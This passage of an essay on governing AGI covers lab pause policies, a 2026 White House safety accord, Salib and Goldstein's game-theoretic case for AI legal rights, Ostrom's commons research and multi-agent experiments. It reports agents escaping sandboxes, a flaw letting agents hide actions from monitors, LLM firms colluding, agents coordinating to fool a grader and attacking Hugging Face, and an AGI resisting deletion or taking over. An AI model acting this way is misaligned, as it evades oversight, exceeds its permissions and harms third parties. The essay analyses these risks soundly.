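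The employee seems right about the text, but that doesn't settle the complaint. People may have supported the company, or worked for it, because they thought it would keep the promise. In a repeated game, other developers also act partly on what they expect from Anthropic, so even a permitted revision can make cooperation harder.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, but these depend on what competitors do. It will delay if necessary when it has a significant lead and clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors have contained catastrophic risk better than it has. In the first case it would be acting like the comfortable leader in the race model, and in the second like a player who cooperates as long as the others do. Anthropic needs good information about rivals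 to apply either promise, and it admits that it often won't have enough. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

OpenAI did pause training a few months later, for a different reason. In September one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, some of which let them escape their restricted environments and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic also paused some of its training in 2026.

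These pauses support the view that companies will correct mistakes without a grand plan. OpenAI acted within weeks, and no rival had to agree first. But 11 days set it back much less than a year would have, and OpenAI alone decided when it was safe to restart. In a pilot review, METR and the research group Redwood Research had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified this.

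Also in September, Dario Amodei called for a global slowdown in developing advanced AI, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. President Trump argued that the United States could not let China take the lead. The endorsements could help a great deal if each company would slow down willingly if the others did. But a company that would prefer to race ahead while the others waited would also have good reason to endorse a slowdown.

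On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, companies will monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing problems. The accord was signed after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had gone beyond their test environments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes it as a light approach to regulation.

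Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord establishes no common auditor or testing method. In Hadfield and Weingast's terms, it lacks an agreed way to decide what counts as a breach. If one company's auditor accepts something that another's would reject, customers can't easily tell which company to avoid. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so this could improve.

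Officials and companies met again on 3 December and set some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have board committees review their compliance by then. Deadlines make some breaches easier to notice, since it should be fairly obvious in January if a company has no auditor, but there is still no fine for missing one. A company that lied about its auditor might get into trouble with investors or consumer-protection officials, but one that openly decided not to hire an auditor probably wouldn't.

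Laws can add the missing penalty. California, New York and the European Union have moved to require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic says that voluntary policies like its own helped to shape these rules. Illinois has passed a law on audits. But a legal penalty may still be too small. California's law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so even if the state caught every violation, the fine alone would deter only violations worth less than $1 million to the developer. A month's lead over a rival could be worth far more to a large developer. The law may have more effect by giving employees, insurers and customers a public standard for judging companies and imposing penalties of their own.

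## Can trade and legal rights keep peace between humans and AGI?

Fines and auditors put pressure on the companies that own AI systems, but an AGI that could resist its owner would also need its own reasons to keep the peace. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law could provide those reasons. They want AI systems to be able to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harms them, much as corporations can. Their aim is to keep people safe, so their argument doesn't depend on whether an AI system can feel anything.

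### Why both sides would attack

Salib and Goldstein consider an AI whose goals at least partly conflict with people's and that can anticipate what others will do. It is moderately powerful, meaning that people can't reliably control it but it can't be sure of beating them.

Under today's law, an AGI belongs to the company that made it. If a port's AGI has goals that match its owner's by 40%, and a new model's would match by 80%, the owner has good reason to delete the old one. The old AGI has good reason to resist, since it can't achieve anything once deleted. The police and perhaps the army would side with the owner, so the AGI has reason to disable them too. Half-measures are dangerous for both sides, because a weakened opponent may recover and strike back.

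Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which humans and AI can each attack or ignore the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes deleting or retraining the AI. Ignoring means leaving the other side alone. In each pair of payoffs, the AI's is listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
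| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, but here defecting means going to war rather than breaking a testing agreement. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to delete it and has nothing more to lose.

The numbers are invented and only their order matters, but that order depends on assumptions about war, mainly that striking first is a big advantage and that the winner keeps most of what it wanted. Suppose a war would wreck the power grid that the winner needs, so that a lone attack brings the attacker only 2,500. Each side would then prefer to ignore an opponent that ignored it, and peace would be possible without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might fit, and say they chose this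 one partly because it is the hardest to escape. The game is therefore a good test of a remedy, but weak evidence that war would happen by default.

### Why decent treatment may not be enough

The obvious way to treat an AI kindly would be to give it a right not to be deleted or given new goals by force. People could still make it work for them almost all the time, which Salib and Goldstein call exploiting it. In their example, an AI that obeys under these conditions gets a payoff of 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. This allows a limited kind of peace, because the AI would get only 1,000 from war and the humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

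It is a fragile one. Let *A* be what a lone attack brings, and let *t* be the part of it that humans hand over by treating the AI decently. The AI obeys only if *t* is more than 1,000. Humans go on exploiting it only if *A* − *t* is more than 3,000. Both can be true only if

*A* > 4,000.

With *A* at 5,000, a *t* of 1,500 produces a stable peace. With *A* at 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no amount of decent treatment produces a stable peace. Even when the peace is stable, kindness could end it, because if people felt sorry for the AI and left it alone, the AI could get 5,000 by attacking them.

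The AI would also have trouble trusting humans to honor the right. Anything the AI gains from decent treatment comes out of the humans' share, so humans would always gain by taking it back. If they expected the AI to become stronger than them, they would have another reason to attack while they could still win.

### Many small trades

Contracts avoid some of these problems because both sides can gain from them. The port's AGI might want computing time for its own project, such as finding prime numbers, while the port wants a better flood forecast. Without a court, each would be tempted to take what the other offered and give nothing back. Salib and Goldstein give this exchange the same payoffs as the testing agreement. If a court makes a cheat pay damages, the payoff for cheating alone falls from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 each side gets when both are honest.

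Salib and Goldstein think that humans and AGI would gain more from trade than from war if they could make enough ordinary sales to each other. Courts can enforce those sales, but they couldn't enforce a promise not to start a war, because there might be no courts left afterwards. Each trade gives each side a gain of only 3, while a lone attack gives the attacker 5,000, but the attack can happen only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001 and can keep trading.

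This arithmetic overstates the incentive to keep the peace. In the model, a party that attacks ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. Salib and Goldstein's appendix has a smaller version in which three trades bring 12 and a lone attack brings 10, so both sides trade. But a party that kept the 8 from its first two trades and then attacked would have 18. A war might destroy some of those earlier gains, but probably not all of them.

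It is better to compare an attack with the trade still to come. If *d* is again the weight on the next round, here the next trade, all future trade is worth 3/(1 − *d*), and this is at least 5,000 when

*d* ≥ 0.9994.

With one trade a day, each side would have to value next year at least 80% as much as this year, after allowing for the chance that trade ends before then. With one trade a week, the minimum rises to 97%. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that impatience would generally just mean more trades were needed to keep the peace. But if either side values next year less than the minimum, no number of later trades is enough. Larger or more frequent trades would lower the minimum, and Salib and Goldstein expect billions of contracts.

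They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. Countries that trade more also tend to fight less, although Britain and Germany were important trading partners in 1914. All of this evidence is about people, who share a need for food and a fear of death that an AGI may not have.

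Even when trade is worth more than war, war remains an equilibrium. A side that expects an attack does better to attack too, since its payoff is then 1,000 rather than nothing. Each side therefore needs some reason to expect peace, and Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help provide one.

### Designed rights and unplanned peace

The proposal mixes planning and emergence. Legislators would deliberately write the rights, but nobody would plan the trades between AI systems and people, and peace would come from their separate bargains. Hayek described this combination when he allowed that a spontaneous order could rest on deliberately made rules.

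The rights might also emerge without anyone planning them. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours often settle disputes by custom, with little attention to the law. If trade with AGI is so valuable, people might start honouring its contracts without being told to. Salib and Goldstein reply that custom works best in small communities where the same people keep meeting, and an economy full of AGI would be enormous and impersonal. A judge is unlikely to enforce a contract that the law doesn't recognise, and a company is unlikely to open a bank account for a model it is about to replace, so someone has to go through the slow process of changing the law.

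Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, offers some support for a middle course. In his simulations, people and AI did well together under moderate governance. Too little governance could let one side dominate, and too much could stifle development. But he built governance into the equations as a stabilising force, so this result is not very surprising.

### What people would have to sell

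Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to offer. They may remain better than AI at some jobs for a long time, such as delicate work with their hands. But an AGI could gain from trading with people even if it were better at everything, because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up to do a job.

| | Chips in an hour | Meals in an hour | What one chip costs |
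|---|---|---|---|
| **AGI** | 100 | 100 | 1 meal |
| **Person** | 1 | 4 | 4 meals |

They agree on a price of 2 meals a chip. The person cooks for an hour, sells 2 of the 4 meals, and ends up with 2 meals and a chip. Working alone, the person would have spent the whole hour on the chip and had nothing to eat. The AGI gets 2 meals for one chip, whereas cooking them itself would have cost it two. (An AGI doesn't eat, but it could use the meals to pay the people who repair its data centres.)

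The AGI gains from trading with people only because something limits how much it can do. Salib and Goldstein expect that limit to be computer chips or energy. The AGI's own time is unlikely to be the limit, since it can run more copies of itself. People are useful workers if chips are scarce, because they don't need advanced chips to stay alive, but if energy is scarce, they use up energy the AGI is short of.

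A person who cooks for eight hours makes 32 meals. The AGI would have to give up making 32 chips to cook them itself, so it will pay at most 32 chips for the day's work. Suppose the land and energy needed to keep this person alive for a day could instead run the AGI for half an hour, making 50 chips. The AGI can then pay up to 50 chips for the land and energy, which is more than the person can earn. The person still has a comparative advantage in cooking, but can no longer make a living from it.

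Something like this happened to horses. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules early in the twentieth century, but only about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a plough, but its work was no longer worth the cost of its oats and pasture. Unlike horses, people can own property, so those with enough land and power stations could live off them, or rent some out to AI, even if nobody wanted their labour. Their safety would then depend on the AGI respecting their property when it no longer needed them.

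Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would stop protecting people if AI were short of energy and people had nothing else it wanted. The AI would then do best to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would solve the shortage first, perhaps by building fusion reactors. That might happen, but an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible could use any amount of extra energy, and fusion reactors wouldn't create more land.

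### When one side can win outright

Peace also depends on war remaining destructive. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has a 50% chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more than that. The first row of the table shows their example, and the other rows repeat the calculation for a stronger AI.

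| AI's chance of winning | Resources destroyed by war | Least the AI would accept | Least humans would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| 99% | 1% | 98% | 1% |

The second row leaves as much room for a deal as the first, but people might get as little as 8% of everything. The third leaves almost no room for a deal, and a small misjudgement by either side could start a war. So peace could survive a large gap in power if fighting still caused heavy losses, though perhaps on terms people would hate.

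Salib and Goldstein think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to lose nothing by going to war, since people facing defeat could destroy what it wanted. They suggest that people develop ways to shut AI down, which could deter an attack even if these methods worked only some of the time. Another idea is a "dead hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AI took over. Such a system might go off by mistake, and an AI would have reason to disable it before trying to take over.

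*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that once AGI surpasses human capabilities, people can no longer enforce an equilibrium. The hoped-for alternative is a relationship in which each side considers the other's goals as well as its own, and people would have to start building it before that happens. Such a relationship might last longer than a balance of threats, but it requires an AGI that cares about people to some extent. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is attractive because it might work with an AGI that doesn't.

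An AGI that expected to be much stronger in a few years could trade until then and attack afterwards. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AI systems might have to report how they use computing power, and the law could forbid them to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped the AI become ungovernable, even if the breach had harmed nobody yet. Compliance would be as hard to verify as the three months of testing.

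*Against Coercion* (2026) relies much more on the AI's own interests. It would give AI systems ownership of the computing resources they need and of their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. That ownership would be as inalienable as a person's right to their own body. The paper argues that a superintelligent AI would keep the bargain even if it had only pretended to share human values, partly because these rights would also protect AI agents from each other. Hanson relied on the same motive, but it doesn't protect people if the agents can agree on a law that excludes humans. Inalienable ownership would also make it harder for a court to shut down an AI system that broke the rules.

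### Promises that an AGI could believe

An AGI would have to trust people as well. A parliament that grants rights can repeal them, and AI systems without votes couldn't stop it. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and immigrants often can't vote either, yet most governments don't take their property because doing so would drive away their business. But governments don't always follow their own interests. Salib and Goldstein also mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized so much from merchants of Jewish descent that foreign traders became reluctant to do business in Portugal.

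Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, before AI systems are strong enough to demand them. People would then be giving up something they could have kept, which is better evidence of sincerity than words alone. The main risk is that the rights might be hard to take away again. Salib and Goldstein reply that if AI systems did something terrible, people would probably unite to override those rights.

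That is reassuring for people, but it makes the promise less credible to an AI system, which could behave perfectly and still lose everything because of what another system did. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI rights are compatible with an off-switch if people use it under due process, which could reduce this problem. For example, a judge could order the shutdown of a port's agents on evidence about those agents, but not because another company's agents had attacked a hospital. In an emergency, the hearing would have to come after the shutdown, as it does when the police arrest somebody.

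Developers have made some much smaller promises. In November 2025, Anthropic said it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, with rare exceptions. It also said it would interview models about their preferences before retiring them, but it did not promise to act on those preferences. Preserving weights costs little, so the promise is easier to believe, but keeping it is weaker evidence that the company can be trusted. The promise addresses one danger in Salib and Goldstein's game, because a stored model might run again one day.

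Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025 that developers make deals with AI systems whose goals differ from the ones the developers intended. A system might reveal its real goals, or help with safety research, in return for resources to use later. The deal could be worthwhile for a system with little chance of taking over. But no court would enforce it today, and the developer might go bankrupt before it had to provide the resources. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising AI as a legal person. Developers routinely test models in staged situations, so a model offered a deal has good reason to suspect another test. Developers could make honest offers more believable by keeping a public record of the deals they had honoured.

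### Many players, copies and growing wealth

The game has only two players, although thousands of companies and agencies would make their own decisions. Salib and Goldstein answer that scholars of war often treat whole countries as single players, that copies of one AGI might act as a single decision-maker if they had the same goals and could coordinate, and that the first AGI might draw investment away from any others. Treating the copies as one player is plausible, but treating people that way is less so. Suppose nine companies honour their contracts with AI systems and a tenth secretly deletes its systems to avoid paying them. An AGI that couldn't tell the companies apart might treat all ten as enemies. Public courts and records would help it distinguish them, which is an argument for the rights. But the two-player model doesn't show how well those courts and records would work.

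Copying also threatens trade between humans and AGI. If an AGI can start another copy whenever a job pays more than the copy costs to run, copies will take such jobs until pay falls to that cost, which may be too little for a person to live on. Millions of coordinated copies could also become strong enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems a right to copy themselves. Somebody would still have to stop AI systems from copying themselves illegally and stop companies from copying them.

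Others object that AI systems may have no moral status, meaning that nothing can happen to them that is good or bad in a morally important way. Salib and Goldstein reply that corporations have no feelings and still sign contracts. Philosophers and scientists may take a very long time to agree on which AI systems are conscious, but people can observe how the systems behave. If some systems do turn out to matter morally, the right to make their own bargains might serve them better than protections designed by people who had to guess what was good for them. But the reply works only if granting these rights makes people safer. Otherwise, people would be sharing property with machines that might get nothing out of it.

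The most serious objection is that AI systems could use their rights to become rich and then powerful. Salib and Goldstein argue that the rights would make little difference to weak systems, which people can control anyway, or to overwhelmingly strong ones, which could do as they liked. They think war with systems between these extremes is practically certain without rights, so at worst the rights would delay it.

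The case for giving AI rights depends heavily on war being likely without them. Suppose people would lose an early war half the time, while with rights there is a 10% chance of a later war, which they would always lose because the AI would be much stronger by then. Rights then reduce the risk of defeat if the chance of an early war without them was above 20%, and increase it if the chance was lower. Somebody who expects developers to keep AI under control, or to give it decent goals, could reasonably refuse to grant them.

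People could also lose their influence without a war. AI systems that saved and reinvested their earnings might come to own most of the economy, which would be a legal form of gradual disempowerment. By the model's standard, this would be a success as long as people earned more than they could have won by fighting. A government could slow the process by taxing the AI systems' wealth. But taxing it too heavily would make their property rights, and the government's promise to respect them, worth very little.

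## Do designed institutions do better than ones that grow by themselves?

Giving AI systems property rights would require legislators to write laws for a situation nobody has experienced. They could instead wait for people and AI systems to develop their own customs. Nobody has tried either approach with AGI, but people have designed some institutions and let others grow for thousands of years, and researchers have recently watched groups of AI agents do both on a small scale.

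### Fishing grounds, wells and police stations

Near Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they began experimenting with a rota. Each September they drew lots for a list of fishing spots, and every day each boat moved to the next one, so everybody got a turn at the good places. The rota needed hardly any policing, because a fisher who found somebody else in his spot would object at once. In *Analyzing Institutional Failures and Fragilities*, Elinor Ostrom contrasts Alanya with two other Turkish fishing areas, Bodrum and the Bay of Izmir. Fishers there failed to establish effective rules, so the waters were overcrowded and they lost much of their profit to competition.

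Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for this work, found many communities that shared a fishery or a pasture without ruining it, and without government control or private ownership. Many scholars had assumed that one or the other was necessary. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, villagers agreed in 1517 that nobody could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter.

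No government planned these rules, but people worked to develop them. The Alanya fishers, for example, spent about a decade trying out versions of their rota. The rota might look unplanned to a minister in Ankara, but the fishers could fairly say they designed it. So Ostrom's evidence counts against leaving everything to a central planner, but it doesn't support doing nothing.

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom identified eight features that lasting arrangements tended to share. The last column of the table, which is not from Ostrom, lists difficulties that AI agents might add.

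| Design principle | At a fishery or pasture | Difficulty with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may fish, and where | An agent can have a thousand copies by lunchtime |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Winter hay limits the number of cows | Conditions may change every few months |
| Users help to change the rules | Fishers agree on the rota | People may not want agents to have a vote |
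| Monitors who answer to the users | Fishers watch each other's boats | Agents may act too fast for people to watch |
| Penalties that start small | A small fine, then a larger one | The owner of a banned agent can start another |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A meeting in the coffeehouse | Agents may have thousands of disputes a day |
| Freedom to organise | The government lets the rota stand | Governments may have good reason to stop agents organising |
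| Layers of organisation in large systems | Canal groups within a river authority | No authority covers the whole world |

Ostrom's fishers also cared whether there would be fish next year, but a port agent whose supplier will replace it in March may have no such interest. In laboratory experiments, people who shared a resource took less of it once they were allowed to talk to each other, even though nobody could enforce their promises. Letting AI agents talk to each other is less obviously good, because they might then cooperate against the people they work for.

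Rules that work locally may also fail on a larger scale. In San Bernardino County, California, people were pumping groundwater faster than nature replaced it. They went to court and set up a special district, as users of nearby basins had done with some success, but the excessive pumping continued. Ostrom found that these methods worked less well for a region than for a single basin, and AGI would need rules that cover a much larger area than a county.

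One response to this problem is polycentric governance, in which many decision-making centres are formally independent but take each other into account. In the 1970s Ostrom and her colleagues compared American police departments, and found no case in which a large centralised department did better than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But radio systems and crime laboratories worked better when only a few organisations ran them. Ports could split the work similarly, with each making its own decisions about monitoring agents and all using the same safety test, though this would work less well for dangers that cross borders.

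### Constitutions, borrowed laws and grand schemes

Written constitutions are among the most deliberately designed institutions. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimated that half of those adopted since 1789 last no more than 19 years. If the risk of ending were the same every year, about 16% would reach 50 years. Constitutions lasted longer when more groups took part in making them and when they were easier to amend. Detailed constitutions also outlasted vague ones, perhaps because drafters who settle more questions in advance leave less to fight about.

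A constitution can last without being good. The Soviet constitution of 1936 lasted 41 years, though the government never honored its promise of freedom of speech. We also can't use these figures to judge whether countries would have done better without written constitutions, since nearly all of them have one. But anyone who writes permanent rules for AGI should probably expect people to replace them within a few decades, unless AI makes the rules much harder to change.

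Many countries have copied their laws from other countries. In *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard compared 49 countries and found that the way a country received foreign law mattered more than which legal tradition it came from. Legal institutions worked better where people had adapted the law to their own needs or already knew its basic ideas. Japan, for example, postponed its first civil code in 1892 after a fierce public argument, and then rewrote it. Colonies rarely had that chance, but they also differed from Japan in many other ways, so adaptation may not fully explain the difference in how well their legal institutions worked. The finding could matter for AI because most governments will probably copy their AI laws from a few large ones, and a law written for the port of Rotterdam may not suit a small port with two inspectors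 and an unreliable power supply.

The political scientist James Scott described some of the worst failures of planning in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of spruce, which were easy to count and sold well for one generation of trees. The next generation grew poorly, partly because the foresters had cleared the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil healthy. In the 1970s Tanzania moved at least five million people into planned villages, often far from the fields they knew, and farming suffered badly. Scott thought the most disastrous schemes combined an oversimplified official picture, excessive faith in science, a state willing to use force, and a public too weak to resist.

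Scott chose failures, so his book can't show how often planning fails. The eradication of smallpox was also an ambitious scheme led by experts, and it worked. AI might weaken his argument about local knowledge, because an AI system could gather far more of it than Tanzanian officials had. But the villagers also lacked the power to refuse, which better information wouldn't have changed.

Institutions that grow by themselves can be just as cruel. For centuries many Chinese families crippled their daughters by binding their feet, largely because a family that stopped alone would have hurt its daughter's chances of finding a husband. Gerry Mackie, in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), credits reformers who persuaded families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The custom had lasted roughly a thousand years but collapsed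 within about a generation. The reformers planned this change, and it is hard to see how waiting longer would have helped.

### Conventions that no agent chose

Footbinding was a convention that people followed because they expected others to. Groups of AI agents can develop conventions too. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from the same list of ten. They gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could remember only its last five turns, and its instructions didn't mention a group. With three of the four models tested, all 24 agents were choosing the same letter by about the fifteenth round, while the oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached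 agreement.

The winning letter wasn't purely a matter of chance. In a version with only Q and M, agents using the model Llama 3.1 had no clear preference on their first turn, choosing M 50.8% of the time. By their third turn they chose it about 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to similar failures. After failing to match twice, agents that had tried M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, while those that had tried Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. Groups therefore tended to settle on M, though a test of a single new agent would have found no bias. Port agents might likewise treat every shipping line equally when tested alone, but all end up serving the biggest lines first after months of dealing with each other.

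Bigger groups can make the result more predictable without making it better. According to *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), a large enough group that reaches agreement always settles on the same word. The size needed ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A Llama model preferred "straight" to "gay" on its own, but this preference could reverse in groups of six or more, a change that a test on five agents would have missed.

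Flint Ashery and colleagues also planted agents that always chose the letter the group had rejected. The whole group switched once these agents made up a large enough share of it, which ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter. Some Llama 3.1 groups switched from the weaker letter without any planted agents. So a few reformers might be able to fix a bad convention among AI agents, as the campaigners against footbinding did, but a few hackers might also be able to ruin a good one.

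Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have learned such games from their training data. When they showed a model the instructions, its response identified a coordination game and described repeating a successful move as the best choice. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that the models they asked all described the game as one played with a single partner. If every pair had stuck to its first success, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed.

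The reply is convincing about bias, since it is hard to see why a textbook would teach a model to prefer M after two failures. It is slightly less convincing about agreement, because the game rewards matching and the agents may have known that from the start. The game was also easier than most of life in that every letter earned the same reward, whereas a rule about whose ship goes first makes somebody wait.

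### Two firms and a rulebook

Agents with more at stake may develop arrangements that suit themselves at other people's expense. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two AI-run firms that sell the same two products. In each round, both firms decide how much of each product to make, and a product's price falls as the firms make more of it. Economists call this a Cournot market. The firms can't talk to each other, but they can see what happened in earlier rounds.

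The firms can earn more by quietly dividing the market between them. The experiment was based on an earlier one by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which the price of a product is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is total output. In one version, each firm pays 40 a unit to make its better product and 50 a unit to make the other. If the firms compete in both products, each price settles at about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only its better product, the most profitable price is 70 and each firm earns 1,800 a round, while customers pay more and get fewer units.

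Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran their market 90 times under each of three conditions, with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The firms had no rules in the first condition and written instructions not to collude in the second. In the third, a program watched for signs that firms were dividing the market and could warn, fine or suspend a firm, which could later regain its good standing. Collusion counted as severe if, for example, a firm's specialisation was more than 2.5 times what ordinary competition would produce.

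| | No rules | Written instructions | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average score, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |

The written instructions made little difference on average, and firms using GPT-5 Mini colluded more with them than without. But these instructions were only text in the prompt, and a constitution that developers use in training might work better. Monitoring and penalties reduced the average score in all six combinations of models.

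The penalties rely on the same calculation as a fine for spying on cargo. With the numbers above, each firm gains about 356 a round by dividing the market. The lowest fine took 35% of a round's profit, or 630 out of 1,800, so it would outweigh the gain if the monitor caught the firm at least 57% of the time. The highest fine took the whole profit, so catching the firm about 20% of the time would be enough. The threat alone was seldom enough to deter the firms, as the monitor had to act at least once in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in total.

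The experiment may make the designed rules look better than they were. The monitor punished some of the same patterns that the researchers counted as collusion, so firms that found a subtler way to cooperate would have gone undetected. Firms also received a new notice every round, and those reminders may explain part of the effect. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had also tuned the penalties in earlier trials, and they acknowledge that agents might learn to get around fixed thresholds.

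The markets without rules were also not a fair test of what might grow over time, because nobody outside the two firms could respond. In a real market, customers might complain or a third firm might undercut them both. The two firms did form a cartel, which is also an institution and benefited its members.

### What the agents built in July 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems built something much more elaborate. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), one agent started the main message board on 8 July, and within hours more than 50 were using it. Many looked for a way to fool the program that marked their work, so that they could pass even if their exercise was impossible.

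The agents soon divided up the work. One became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of the total while it was active. Agents that took on this work often passed parts of it to others. Nine of the 30 agents that METR sampled had at some point received work that came from this coordinator. Agents also used signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with each other's work, though they still had some disputes.

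Some agents became recruiters. They looked for agents that had nearly used up the budget for their exercise and pressed them to try experiments that might ruin their own scores but help everyone else. One recruiter told an agent that it had no score left to lose and could save hundreds of others.

By 11 July the search had led the agents to Hugging Face, where they hoped to find out how the marking worked. METR counted 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but they thought it would help the shared project and were generally inclined to help each other.

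This community had some of the features Ostrom found in successful fisheries, including rules that its members made for themselves and ways to protect shared equipment. But the people at Hugging Face who had to deal with the consequences had no say in any of it. OpenAI had also designed a rule that the agents should work alone, but its systems didn't enforce it.

The agents also wasted a lot of effort because they wrongly believed that the marking program would check how they had reached their answers. They had found a way to produce passing answers within hours, but hundreds of them then spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. In Hayek's markets, people can learn from prices when they are wasting their effort. The agents had no comparable signal, and talking to each other probably helped the false belief to spread.

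METR based this account on six days of work at OpenAI and had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to analyse most of the material, so some of the figures may be wrong. It is also unclear how much the coordination helped. The coordinating agents achieved some things they probably couldn't have done alone, but they never found a general way to fool the marking program during the period METR studied.

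### Economies made of agents

The Hugging Face agents had no money to spend, but other agents may soon buy, sell and hire on a large scale. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, sorts economies of such agents by whether people set them up intentionally or they emerge on their own, and by how easily they and the human economy can affect each other. The table gives an example of each kind from the port.

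| | Closed to the human economy | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Intentional** | Researchers let port agents trade with play money | A government licenses an exchange where agents buy berths |
| **Emergent** | Agents in a sealed test start to swap computing time | Port agents begin to pay each other for berths, and shipping costs rise |

Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading by default for an economy that is both emergent and open. Trouble in it could spread quickly to people's jobs and savings. A closed economy would be safer, but as with the testing agreement, no company would want to be the only one to seal off its agents. Sealed-off agents also can't do much useful work for anyone outside, and events in July 2026 showed that the isolation may fail.

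A small open society of agents already exists. OpenClaw is software that lets people run their own agents on the internet. By early 2026, more than 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network built for them, though only about 12% were active during the period researchers studied. *Governance by Design* checks this society against its own list of sixteen institutions, each divided into four functions. At most 19% of the 64 functions existed, and none of the institutions coordinated with each other. Developers had built ways for agents to find, talk to and pay each other, but almost nothing to govern them. Dozens of other teams building tools for agents had left similar gaps.

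This makes commercial sense, because a payment system is easier to sell than a court. But one author both wrote the checklist and did the scoring. OpenClaw was also only a few months old, and a Swiss village would probably have scored badly at that age too. The gaps are therefore better evidence of what developers build first than of what they will never build.

### Seven principles and what agents may do with them

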